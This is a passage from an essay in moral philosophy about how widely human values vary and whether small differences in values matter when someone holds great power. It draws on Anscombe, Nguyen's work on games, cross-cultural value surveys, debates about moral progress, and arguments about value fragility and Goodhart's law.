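Street also uses the eccentrics against moral realism. If moral truth didn't depend on what anyone values, Street argues, we would probably be as hopeless at recognising it as Caligula or the grass-counter, just as the holder of a lottery ticket has probably lost. Another of Chappell's posts, *moral lottery* (2011), answers that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how lotteries work, and that nothing similar makes every possible set of values equally likely to be true. Treating them as equally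 likely relies on the principle of indifference, which also caused problems for attempts to count the possible goals of an AI.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the eccentrics are making a mistake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how reason could criticise what people want for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Jeroen Hopster (2017) builds on Street's view and argues that it can capture as much objectivity as ordinary people believe in, which varies with the subject. In a study Hopster cites, people treated the morality of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60–85% of cases, but that of early abortion in only 15%. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right, because a Caligula would be just as dangerous whether or not he had made a philosophical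 mistake.

### The saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe denied that people can want just anything. In *Intention* (1957), she invites the reader to tell someone, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what it is for. If you answer that it isn't for anything and you simply want it, they will look for something that might make the mud attractive to you. Perhaps it is a symbol, or is pleasant to touch, or you want something to call your own. If you reject every suggestion and explain that, according to philosophers, anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe thinks you are talking nonsense. On her view, a want is intelligible only if the person sees its object as good in some way.

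People do have urges they see no good in, such as the urge to check a locked door for the tenth time. These urges are poor examples of what people value, because people would usually be glad to lose them.

Anscombe's rule also permits more goals than it may seem to. She thinks even Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good, can explain himself, because evil lets him keep his liberty and refuse to submit. Wanting mud from the river where you grew up would satisfy the rule too. So the rule allows almost any object, and limits only the ways people can find an object attractive. There may be many of these ways, but probably far fewer than there are objects.

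### Wanting to win

Games provide better evidence, because players take up odd goals within minutes. In *Games and the art of agency* (2019), C. Thi Nguyen describes some friends opening a new board game. Nobody cares about the little green tokens until they read in the rules that whoever collects the most wins. Soon they are worrying about their tokens and plotting to steal each other's. When the game ends, they sweep all the tokens into a plastic bag, and if some get lost, they can use pennies instead.

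Nguyen starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Basketball players want the ball to go through the hoop, but they don't come back after hours with a ladder to drop it through. They adopt the goal because of what they have to do to achieve it.

In what Nguyen calls *achievement play*, people play to win, or for the money or fame that winning brings. In *striving play*, they try to win because they want the struggle. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife, for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse, because the couple's matches would become one-sided. Someone who wanted above all to win would accept. In party games such as Twister, the best part is usually when everyone falls over, but it is only funny if they were trying not to.

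Nguyen calls winning a *disposable end* for a striving player, who takes it up for a while, becomes absorbed in it, and then drops it. The absorption is essential. When a friend of Nguyen's was losing at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, the boy kept giving his father cash so that he could bankrupt him again. Players who always remembered that they were there for the struggle would have reason to prolong the game in the same way, and could never play wholeheartedly. Striving players therefore have to put their real purpose out of mind and treat winning almost as a final value. Their ordinary concerns stay in the background, and can interrupt the game if it isn't fun or the fire alarm goes off. Once a game of charades has failed as an icebreaker, winning it seems pointless.

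Nguyen argues that players really want to win, rather than only pretending to, because pretenders have some other goal that guides what they do. For example, a con man who pretends to love a millionaire will do what makes the love convincing, even if it harms the millionaire. But a player who wants to win makes the moves that are most likely to win.

A different doubt comes from Elijah Millgram's earlier argument that nobody can acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. A car salesman might take a pill that makes him want a moon-roof, so that he can sell moon-roofs with enthusiasm. If he then loses the job and can buy one at a discount, he will remember the pill and decide not to. Nguyen replies that the salesman only needed to have the desire, whereas a striving player needs to act on the desire to win, because there is no struggle without trying. The player's reason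 for adopting the goal is therefore also a reason to pursue it.

Nguyen concludes that human agency is more fluid than philosophers had thought. This supports premise 1 less than it may seem to, because Nguyen also argues that the goals of games aren't arbitrary. Designers choose them for the struggle they create. The board-game designer Reiner Knizia calls the scoring system his most important resource, because it gives the players their motivation. The green tokens could have been blue, but changing how players earn them would produce a different game and perhaps a boring one. Nguyen's book *Games* (2020) contrasts the goals of games, which players can drop in an instant, with ordinary values, which are "recalcitrant" and take significant time and effort to change.

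Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, agrees that the desire to win is real but doubts that players keep it separate from the rest of their lives. In Camp's experience, even absorbed players keep noticing how their friends feel. Camp dislikes Monopoly partly because playing it well reveals a real ability to enjoy ruining people. Habits formed in a game can also persist outside it. Someone who plays Monopoly to placate a whining child may become quicker to spot other people's financial weaknesses, and players who only wanted the struggle may find that they badly want to win. If Camp is right, a disposable end can become permanent. Ordinary values can also affect play, since some players can't or won't take up a goal that those values condemn.

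Millgram's reply, *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (2023), warns against treating games as a fair sample of how people act. Designers make games that people will enjoy, and the rules set in advance what counts as success. A chess player can't propose halfway through a match that weakening the enemy king's armies should count as winning. In life, people have to find out what matters, and may discover that a goal they have pursued for years isn't worth having. Players' readiness to accept any objective in the rulebook is therefore weak evidence of what they would accept as the point of their lives.

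Yet the same paper also suggests the boldest argument for premise 1. Perhaps all our final values depend on the abilities that let us play games. Nobody can argue small children into their first concerns, because an argument about what to do only works on someone who already cares about something. Trainee lawyers and scientists likewise have to absorb the standards of their field before they can fully understand the case for them. Both groups may take on goals much as players do, and later forget where the goals came from. Millgram presents this as a possibility to explore. If it is true, what people care about depends heavily on which "games" their upbringing offers. It would still be unclear how many such games there could be, since children may refuse some, as they refuse dull board games.

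### Many objects, few motives

The main objection to the argument from arbitrary goals is that the goals people pursue vary much more than their motives for pursuing them. Nguyen says people play games to have fun, get exercise, relax, develop a skill, beat an opponent, do something difficult, or experience the beauty of their own skilled action. Mastery, status, company and beauty, if read a little broadly, account for much of this list, and for much of why people collect stamps or try to break records. A climber who has to stop because of arthritis may find a good deal of what they miss in chess.

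If the objection is right, people with very different hobbies can have nearly the same values. Suppose the rulers of the future love coins and abolish stamps. A stamp collector who enjoys searching for stamps and spending time with other collectors can switch to coins and lose very little. But a collector who thinks it good in itself that stamps exist would lose what he values, and no number of coins could make up for it.

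The objection has two weaknesses. First, describing motives vaguely makes it easy to get a short list. "Status" covers both the gangster who wants to be feared and the scholar who wants to be admired, and they would build very different worlds. Second, what causes people to value something can differ from what they value. Most parents love their children because of general human dispositions, some of which evolution favoured because they spread genes. But they love the children themselves, and wouldn't swap a daughter for an equally charming child with the same genes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Kirwin quotes, says that his children are so valuable to him because he loves them. A few shared motives can therefore produce billions of different attachments, each to something irreplaceable.

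A goal can also displace the motive that led to it. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and may end up wanting it for itself. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" and gave the example of a former sailor who still longs for the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living.

Nguyen calls a modern form of this *value capture*. People begin with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version of them, often a number, and let it take over. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and a year later is walking on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps. A scholar who set out to understand the world may come to care mainly about citations. Someone playing a game would at some point ask whether it was still worth doing, given their larger purpose, but in value capture that larger purpose has itself changed.

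So the short list of motives doesn't fix what people finally value. A second goal can replace the first, something useful for the second goal can then replace it, and after enough replacements people may care about something that would have baffled them at the start. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the grass-counter, because it happens to real people and doesn't require them to start with unusual motives.

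But value capture doesn't necessarily make people more different. People who want to be healthy in slightly different ways may all end up wanting to walk 10,000 steps a day. Capture also tends to begin with something the person already cared about, and people who notice it often try to undo it. How far it could shift human values depends on who designs the scores and whether anyone still checks that they serve their original purpose.

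### Four tests for an unusual goal

An unusual goal should pass four tests to be good evidence of a large space of values, in the sense that matters to the pessimist.

- *Is it final?* If the person wants it only for the sake of something else, a substitute may do just as well.
- *Does it last?* A goal that ends with the evening won't shape the long-term future.
- *Does it survive reflection?* The person should still want it after learning the relevant facts, including how they came to want it. (A goal that fails here can still do damage if its holder never reflects.)
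- *Would its holder want ever more of it, given unlimited means?* If not, it leaves room for what everyone else wants.

A stamp collector might refuse a perfect forgery of a rare stamp, even if nobody could ever detect it. This suggests a final value, though the collector may just want to have succeeded honestly in the hunt. The passion can last for life, and there is no obvious reason why reflection should destroy it. But it probably fails the last test. Post offices have issued a limited number of stamps, and a machine that could print unlimited copies would spoil the hobby. Even a collection of every stamp ever issued would fit on one planet. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill's book collector, a few stamp collectors might want to fill warehouses with duplicates, but most could get everything they wanted without using other galaxies.

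For a chess player who plays for the struggle, checkmating today's opponent is neither a final goal nor a lasting one. Love of the game may well be both, and after long reflection the player might still say that it made life richer. With unlimited means, the player could find better opponents and perhaps live much longer to play them, which needn't take many resources. A player who thought beautiful games were good in themselves, whoever played them, could use far more. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, so such a player could keep every computer in the universe busy and always want more.

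A monk who has given up everything for God easily passes the first two tests. The reflection test is harder to judge, because his way of life may depend on a belief about God that is either true or false, and he may already have reflected on that belief for forty years. Whether he passes the last test depends on what he thinks God wants. A hermit who hopes to be free of desire will have no use for a galaxy. But the Acoemetae, or "sleepless ones", who were monks in fifth-century Constantinople, prayed in shifts so that the praise of God never stopped. Someone who shared their devotion and believed that more praise is always better could want to fill every galaxy with choirs.

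## How far human values differ now

To find out how much ordinary people's values differ, researchers have surveyed hundreds of thousands of them and read three centuries of reports from anthropologists and travellers. Some of these researchers conclude that people almost everywhere share the same priorities, and others that values are becoming more different between countries. Both conclusions are largely right, because the researchers measured different things.

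### What people share

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) uses surveys from 63 nations. People rated more than fifty values, such as honesty, equality and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi sorted the values into ten groups and compared the average ratings.

Benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to the people close to you) came first. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself) and universalism (which includes social justice and equality for everyone) came next. Security, conformity, achievement and pleasure were in the middle. Excitement, tradition and power came last.

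Schwartz and Bardi measured how far nations agreed by correlating each nation's ten ratings with the average for the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets rose and fell together perfectly. The correlations averaged 0.92 across broad samples of adults from 13 nations, 0.90 for about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and 0.91 for about 19,000 students from 54 nations.

The main exception was Africa, where the correlations averaged 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low. Poor data may explain part of the gap, since the answers in a few samples, several of them African, didn't clearly separate the ten groups. But the African nations agreed closely with one another, so they probably have a different order of priorities.

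These figures compare national averages, which hide a lot of disagreement within countries. If half a country values tradition most and the other half values pleasure most, its average may look much like other countries' averages. People who share a value can also want different outcomes. For example, two nations that both prize loyalty to their own people may go to war because of that loyalty.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used a different kind of evidence to test the theory, mentioned earlier, that morality is a collection of solutions to seven problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping your group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

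Curry and colleagues chose 60 well-documented societies from every region of the world. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 books and articles, and noted each time a paragraph showed people judging one of the seven behaviours good or bad. They recorded 962 such judgements, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

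On average, the researchers found evidence of only 4.4 of the seven values in each society. They found respect for property in 54 societies but fair division in just nine. The gaps may only reflect thin records, since the researchers found more of the values in societies that anthropologists had written more about. The later study *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) used a computer to count moral words in accounts of 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most places.

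A society's approval of a behaviour also reveals little about how people there live. Nearly every society respected property, but Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in who could own what, and that in some, people could own other people. So an abolitionist and a slaveholder may both believe that stealing is wrong.

The seven values don't cover all of morality. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, especially sex and the treatment of the dead. Someone outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, for example, isn't worried about how well he will cooperate. Not everyone accepts all seven, either. Bloom has utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and he knows of anarchists who reject deference to superiors.

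### Where they differ

Some of the sharpest differences between countries concern sex and death. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions about values in the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, worked out each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread.

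By 2022 countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. It grew by 141% for homosexuality and by 42% for obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

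Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement *within* countries followed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. They also found that countries whose citizens disagree a lot, such as India and South Africa, tend to have average values close to the rest of the world's. Similar national averages therefore don't necessarily mean that individuals agree.

Researchers also study values by making people choose between them. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put a game online in which players decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one round, the car can kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

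Worldwide, players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Nearly half a million players also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Whichever of these the researchers used to divide the players, both groups' preferences pointed in the same direction.

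The strength of the preferences varied more. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters: Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American. Players in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters.

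The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, and a game is a poor guide to what people would do in a real crash. Even so, one of their strongest preferences contradicts a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendation that self-driving cars should never choose victims by age.

Perhaps people would agree more if they knew more about ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that included questions about ethics. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. The percentages below count everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and most of the rest chose a different one.

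| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, getting what you want 19%, pleasure or other experiences 13% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals? | Yes 48%, only products such as milk and eggs 26%, neither 18% |
| Should you push one man off a bridge to save five people? | No 56%, yes 22% |
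| Is the death penalty permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

(Roughly, virtue ethicists start from good character, deontologists from duties, and consequentialists from outcomes.)

Of these philosophers, 13% support Ruth's theory of the good life and 19% support Owen's. More than half reject both theories and think that things such as knowledge or friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The philosophers disagree even though they are a fairly uniform group. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and most belonged to the same philosophical tradition.

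The philosophers agreed much more about abortion and the death penalty than about ethical theory. This might be because different theories lead to the same practical conclusions, but shared politics may also explain some of the agreement, since 53% of them favoured socialism and 30% capitalism.

More years of philosophy did little to bring philosophers' views together. Among people who answered both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. Individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but that would not have brought the group closer to agreement.

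### Why researchers find both

Suppose people in two countries prize both family loyalty and fairness, but those in the first put loyalty slightly higher and those in the second put fairness slightly higher. The two countries would look almost identical in a survey like Schwartz and Bardi's, but an official choosing between a nephew and a better-qualified stranger for a job would pick the nephew in the first country and the stranger in the second.

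In Schwartz and Bardi's study, teachers' and students' average ratings of values had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten kinds of value. Teachers cared more about security, tradition and conformity, and students cared more about pleasure and achievement. Curry and colleagues could measure only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. But they had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace.

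People may hold much the same values but weigh them differently, which gives them different value systems. These differences matter mainly when someone has to choose between the values.

The choice of questions also affects how much agreement researchers find. Almost everyone approves of "honesty" or "helping your family", because each person can fill in the details to suit themselves. Social scientists ask about divorce and euthanasia partly because people disagree about them, and they leave out questions that almost everyone would answer the same way, such as whether it is justifiable to torture children for fun. Survey answers therefore can't show what percentage of morality people agree about, since a different questionnaire could produce almost any figure.

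Most of these studies also don't separate final values from instrumental ones, so a high rating for security could reflect either. The question closest to final values was the one to philosophers about what makes a life go well, and their answers were among the more divided.

### What present agreement predicts

Moorhouse and MacAskill give four reasons to doubt that humanity already shares its basic values and only has to sort out the facts. In favour of that view, an optimist can point out that people with very different outlooks agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, and that many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

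*Shared goods are useful for many ends.* This is why Ruth and Owen can agree about malaria. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for.

This reason may apply to moral values too. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence comes first almost everywhere because no group can survive for long unless its members help one another. Curry and colleagues also trace their seven values to the problems of living together. If machines met all of people's needs, people would depend on each other much less, and the pressure that keeps these values alike might weaken. But values that spread because they were useful can persist after they stop being useful. A person who learned kindness in a village that depended on it may stay kind after moving to a city where nobody would notice if they were unkind.

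*People conform under pressure.* In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church taught that God approved of men having several wives. The United States government outlawed the practice, imprisoned some of the husbands, and passed a law in 1887 that let it seize much of the Church's property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he had received a revelation and that the marriages should stop. Today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention countries that gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after they lost the Second World War.

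These cases show that agreement can result from power rather than argument, and that it can still become sincere. Modern Mormons don't secretly want polygamy, and most Germans don't support democracy merely to please the Allies. So the main danger is that people who no longer need anyone's approval, such as the owner of a distant galaxy, would face less pressure to keep their values in line with everyone else's as those values change. It is a lesser concern that people are hiding their real values and will reveal them when it is safe.

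*Most people have done little moral reflection.* They may agree only because they haven't yet thought about ethics enough for their views to diverge. The philosophers' survey gives this some support, since people who have thought about ethics for decades still disagree about its foundations. But it doesn't show that reflection caused their disagreement, because they may have disagreed just as much when they were students.

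*People who agree on first priorities may disagree on later ones.* Two people might each write a list of improvements to the world, starting with curing the easily treated diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Their lists could match for a hundred items and then differ, because the next step towards one person's ideal world would rule out the other's. People have not yet formed views on many of the later items. For example, most have never considered how many new people there should be, or what humanity would owe to conscious computer programs.

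Together these reasons make present agreement weak evidence about the distant future, though they don't show that people will come to disagree. Agreement about the first hundred items is worth having because it would end a great deal of suffering, whatever happened afterwards.

### The argument from moral progress

Another reason for optimism is that moral views seem to have improved already. Two centuries ago slavery was legal in much of the world, almost no women could vote, and crowds gathered to watch executions. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that such changes are evidence for moral realism.

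Huemer points out that over the centuries, in many different societies, attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women and colonies have all moved towards what he calls liberalism, which means treating people as moral equals, respecting individuals, and opposing needless violence and coercion. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each attitude had moved the same way for its own separate reasons. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes that took a few hundred years, and appealing to "culture" leaves unexplained why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Huemer's explanation is that liberalism is roughly true, and that people have gradually overcome the biases that kept them from seeing it. If he is right, people's moral views may continue to get closer to the truth, and therefore to each other.

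Countries can become more liberal without becoming more alike. Between about 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong. On Jackson and Medvedev's scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30.

The political scientist Christian Welzel found a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to *Cultures and Persons*, support for personal freedom over obedience rose in almost every country Welzel studied, but fastest in advanced economies. Jackson and Medvedev's results are less encouraging for liberals. On the seven questions where countries moved apart most, average views became more liberal in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

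Huemer's argument requires only that people have become more liberal over the long run, and forty years of surveys don't refute that. The surveys do count against the claim that the world's values have recently been converging, though the divergence they show is modest. The earliest surveys covered few countries, so large percentage increases in divergence since 1981 may partly reflect which countries joined later. Jackson and Medvedev therefore also looked at 33 countries with surveys in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. On average, these countries moved about 0.01 further from the global midpoint, on the scale from 0 to 1, between the 1990s and the 2000s, and no further in the 2010s.

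The surveys also began in 1981, too late to record some of the greatest changes. By then nearly every country had abolished slavery and given women the vote, and interviewers don't ask about questions that seem settled. Some of the agreement that has since disappeared was probably agreement that homosexuality was wrong, and a liberal might prefer disagreement on this question to a consensus they think is mistaken.

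The gap could close again if slower countries catch up, but *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) gives a reason to think it might not. Talhelm suggests that the effect of modern life sometimes depends on the values a culture already has, whereas many scholars have assumed that it is the same everywhere. Wealth gives people the means to live as they like, and people who start with different values use it differently.

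Talhelm's evidence includes China, where growing rice required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, and growing wheat did not. Rice-growing provinces are more collectivist today, by measures such as how many households contain three generations. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although incomes grew slightly faster in the rice provinces. If prosperity made everyone more individualistic, the difference should have faded as China grew rich. But with only about thirty provinces, a rise of this size could be chance. People's lives may also become more similar even if their values don't. Talhelm accepts that modernisation makes countries more alike in some ways, since it usually lowers birth rates and raises divorce rates, and the world is rapidly losing languages.

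### Other explanations of the trend

Suppose the long liberal trend is real. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations of it that don't involve moral truth.

One possible explanation is that liberal values spread in a single great wave by historical accident, because of who happened to become powerful. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be far more authoritarian. This would answer Huemer's question about why so many cultures changed in the same direction, since the same few countries influenced them all.

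Another explanation is economic. Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial societies, which do better when they educate everyone and let them choose their work. Survey evidence gives this some support, since similar wealth was the best predictor of similar values among the national characteristics that Jackson and Medvedev examined. But scholars disagree about whether prosperity or the change in values comes first. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts the theory that people turn to individualism and self-expression once they are prosperous with the theory that societies can't prosper until reason and humanism have displaced older customs. Welzel found influence in both directions. Hong Kong shows that similarly wealthy places aren't always equally liberal.

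The last of the three explanations is globalisation, which rewards countries for conforming because shared values make trade easier and war less likely. It fits the recent evidence worst of the three, because countries' values have not converged since 1981 despite contact and trade. Globalisation may still explain why governments *claim* to share certain values. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

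Huemer could accept much of the economic explanation. Wealth pays for schools, and people who are safe and educated may think better about ethics. But the two explanations make different predictions, which nobody has yet been able to test, about a world where machines do all the work. Liberal values could fade in that world if they lasted because economies needed free and educated workers, but they have a better chance of surviving if people hold them because they have understood something true.

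Calling the trend progress is also a problem because the same history produced both modern values and the people who now judge them. Even if values had wandered at random, people looking back would see the past gradually approaching their own views. Huemer partly answers this by arguing that random wandering wouldn't explain why attitudes on so many separate issues moved together. But a common cause could explain this whether or not it had anything to do with truth. If the authoritarian powers had won the twentieth century's wars, their philosophers might now be describing a long, coherent, worldwide trend toward obedience as progress.

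People also notice moral improvements more readily than moral decline. A total utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible, might regard shrinking families as a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people to enjoy its prosperity. Few people would count the smaller population as a loss, but many more would be troubled by the growth of prisons, or of factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900. People slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms in 2025.

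Farm animals also show why moral progress might stop, even if it has been real. Slaves, workers and women helped win their own rights by arguing, striking and rebelling, which forced other people to pay attention. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who don't exist yet or digital minds designed never to complain. Others would have to work out what is right in these cases without that pressure. Reflection hasn't yet produced agreement about eating meat even among professional philosophers, of whom 48% accept it and 45% reject it.

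## Whether small differences in values matter when power is great

In ordinary life, people who weigh similar values differently can usually get along. Neighbours who disagree about whether loyalty or fairness matters more can live on the same street for decades, and each will usually be glad that the other is decent. Premise 2, however, is about a world that somebody has *optimised* by searching through everything they could do and choosing whatever best serves their values. Its defenders think that people with slightly different values make similar choices when they have few options, but very different ones when they have almost unlimited power.

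### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have all but one of the values humans have, and he says each would ruin the future.

One mind lacks boredom. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people most enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, and it has done none of these things. The last mind has no interest in conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.)

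Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored the way humans do. Boredom is useful, since an animal that never tried anything new would miss better food, but this only calls for a limited amount of exploring. Most minds that wanted the best results would try various things for a while, settle on the best one, and stick with it more or less forever. Humans want steady novelty for its own sake because of a quirk in how they evolved.

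Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value. His examples suggest that the goods in a future multiply rather than add. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten features, such as novelty, contact with reality and consciousness. A future that is perfect except that nobody is conscious gets 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. The score of 0 fits the thought that a universe with nobody in it is worthless, however impressive its discoveries.

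But even when the features multiply, a future that could be ruined by the complete loss of one would easily survive small errors in all ten. If each falls short by 1%, the product is still about 0.90. Yudkowsky has at times made a stronger claim. *An even deeper atheism* quotes his remark that if you took an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. Since people mostly differ in small ways, premise 2 needs something like this stronger claim.

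### Goodhart's law and the train lines

The main argument for the stronger claim comes from Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, exam results may show fairly well how much pupils have learned until schools start teaching only exam technique.

*Extremal Goodhart* is the version of the law that concerns extreme options. Two measures that agree among ordinary options can disagree among extreme ones, because whatever made them agree no longer holds. For example, sweetness was a fairly good sign of nourishment among the foods our distant ancestors could find, since the sweet ones were mostly ripe fruit. But the sweetest food a modern factory can make may contain no nourishment.

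Carlsmith applies this to values. Someone who optimises very hard for slightly wrong values searches a far larger space of options than anyone has searched before. If the right and wrong values are unrelated in that larger space, you should expect the best possible world by the wrong values to be about as good by the right ones as a world picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is almost certainly worthless. Carlsmith says the argument isn't conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the two sets of values would become unrelated.

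Scott Alexander suggests a reason in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex. A child learns what "happy" means from clear cases. Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. These cases don't settle whether happiness means feeling good or being satisfied with your life, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts without noticing, since they would disagree only about harder cases, such as which countries are happiest. Scandinavian countries come top when surveys ask people to rate their lives, but Latin American countries do when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel.

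Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all learned from the same ordinary cases, so they all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. He compares ordinary life to the track that several San Francisco Bay Area train lines share from Balboa Park to West Oakland, where a passenger can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Unlimited power takes people beyond the shared track, so Alexander's utilitarian ends up filling the universe with rats on heroin, while his believer sings songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

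One person's values can also diverge in this way. Alexander's own intuitions amount to following the Red Line and the Green Line at once, which is possible only as far as West Oakland. He finds both destinations beyond it repellent, so it is hard to say what his ideal world would be. But people like him also have a reason not to go that far, and if most powerful people stayed near the shared track, their worlds would be more alike than the map suggests.

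### Two models

Alexander's title refers to a simpler and much less alarming pattern. People with strong arms tend to have strong grips. The person with the strongest arms still has a very strong grip, but rarely the strongest one. This is what it means for the "tails" of the two measures, their extremes, to "come apart."

To put numbers on this, suppose Ruth can choose among a million possible worlds. Her scores for these worlds and Owen's both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Ruth picks her favourite. The best of a million draws from a normal curve is, on average, about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. Owen's expected score for the same world is Ruth's score times the correlation:

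0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.4

If Owen had chosen the world himself, he could have expected a score of about 4.9 on his scale. Ruth's choice gives him about 4.4, which is just a tenth less, and only about six worlds in a million score higher.

Owen still loses a tenth if Ruth has more power. If she can choose among a trillion worlds, she scores her favourite at about 7.1, and Owen's expected score for it is about 6.4. He is much better off than when she had only a million options, so in this model he should welcome her gaining power.

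The result depends on the correlation being the same among extreme worlds as among ordinary ones. Extremal Goodhart is the claim that it isn't. Alexander also doubts that moral views resemble grip and arm strength, because a believer would see a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a second-best outcome.

A different model shows how agreement could break down. Suppose there are nine goods that Ruth and Owen both want, such as an end to malaria. Each takes one unit of resources and is worth 1 to both of them, and they need each good only once. Ruth and Owen also have one private good each, worth just 0.01 per unit. Ruth's is bliss without desires, and Owen's is satisfied desire without much feeling. Each always wants more of their own private good and sees no value in the other's.

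With 10 units to spend, Ruth buys the nine shared goods, because they give her a hundred times as much value per unit as bliss, and spends the last unit on bliss. Owen gets 9 from her plan, which is 99.9% of the 9.01 he could have got by making the plan himself. An observer could reasonably conclude that they have the same values.

If Ruth now has 1,000,009 units, she buys the same nine goods and spends the remaining million units on bliss. Owen still gets 9, but he could have had 9 + (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 10,009, so he falls to about 0.09% of his maximum.

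| Units Ruth spends | What Owen gets | The most he could get | Share of his maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.01 | 99.9% |
| 109 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
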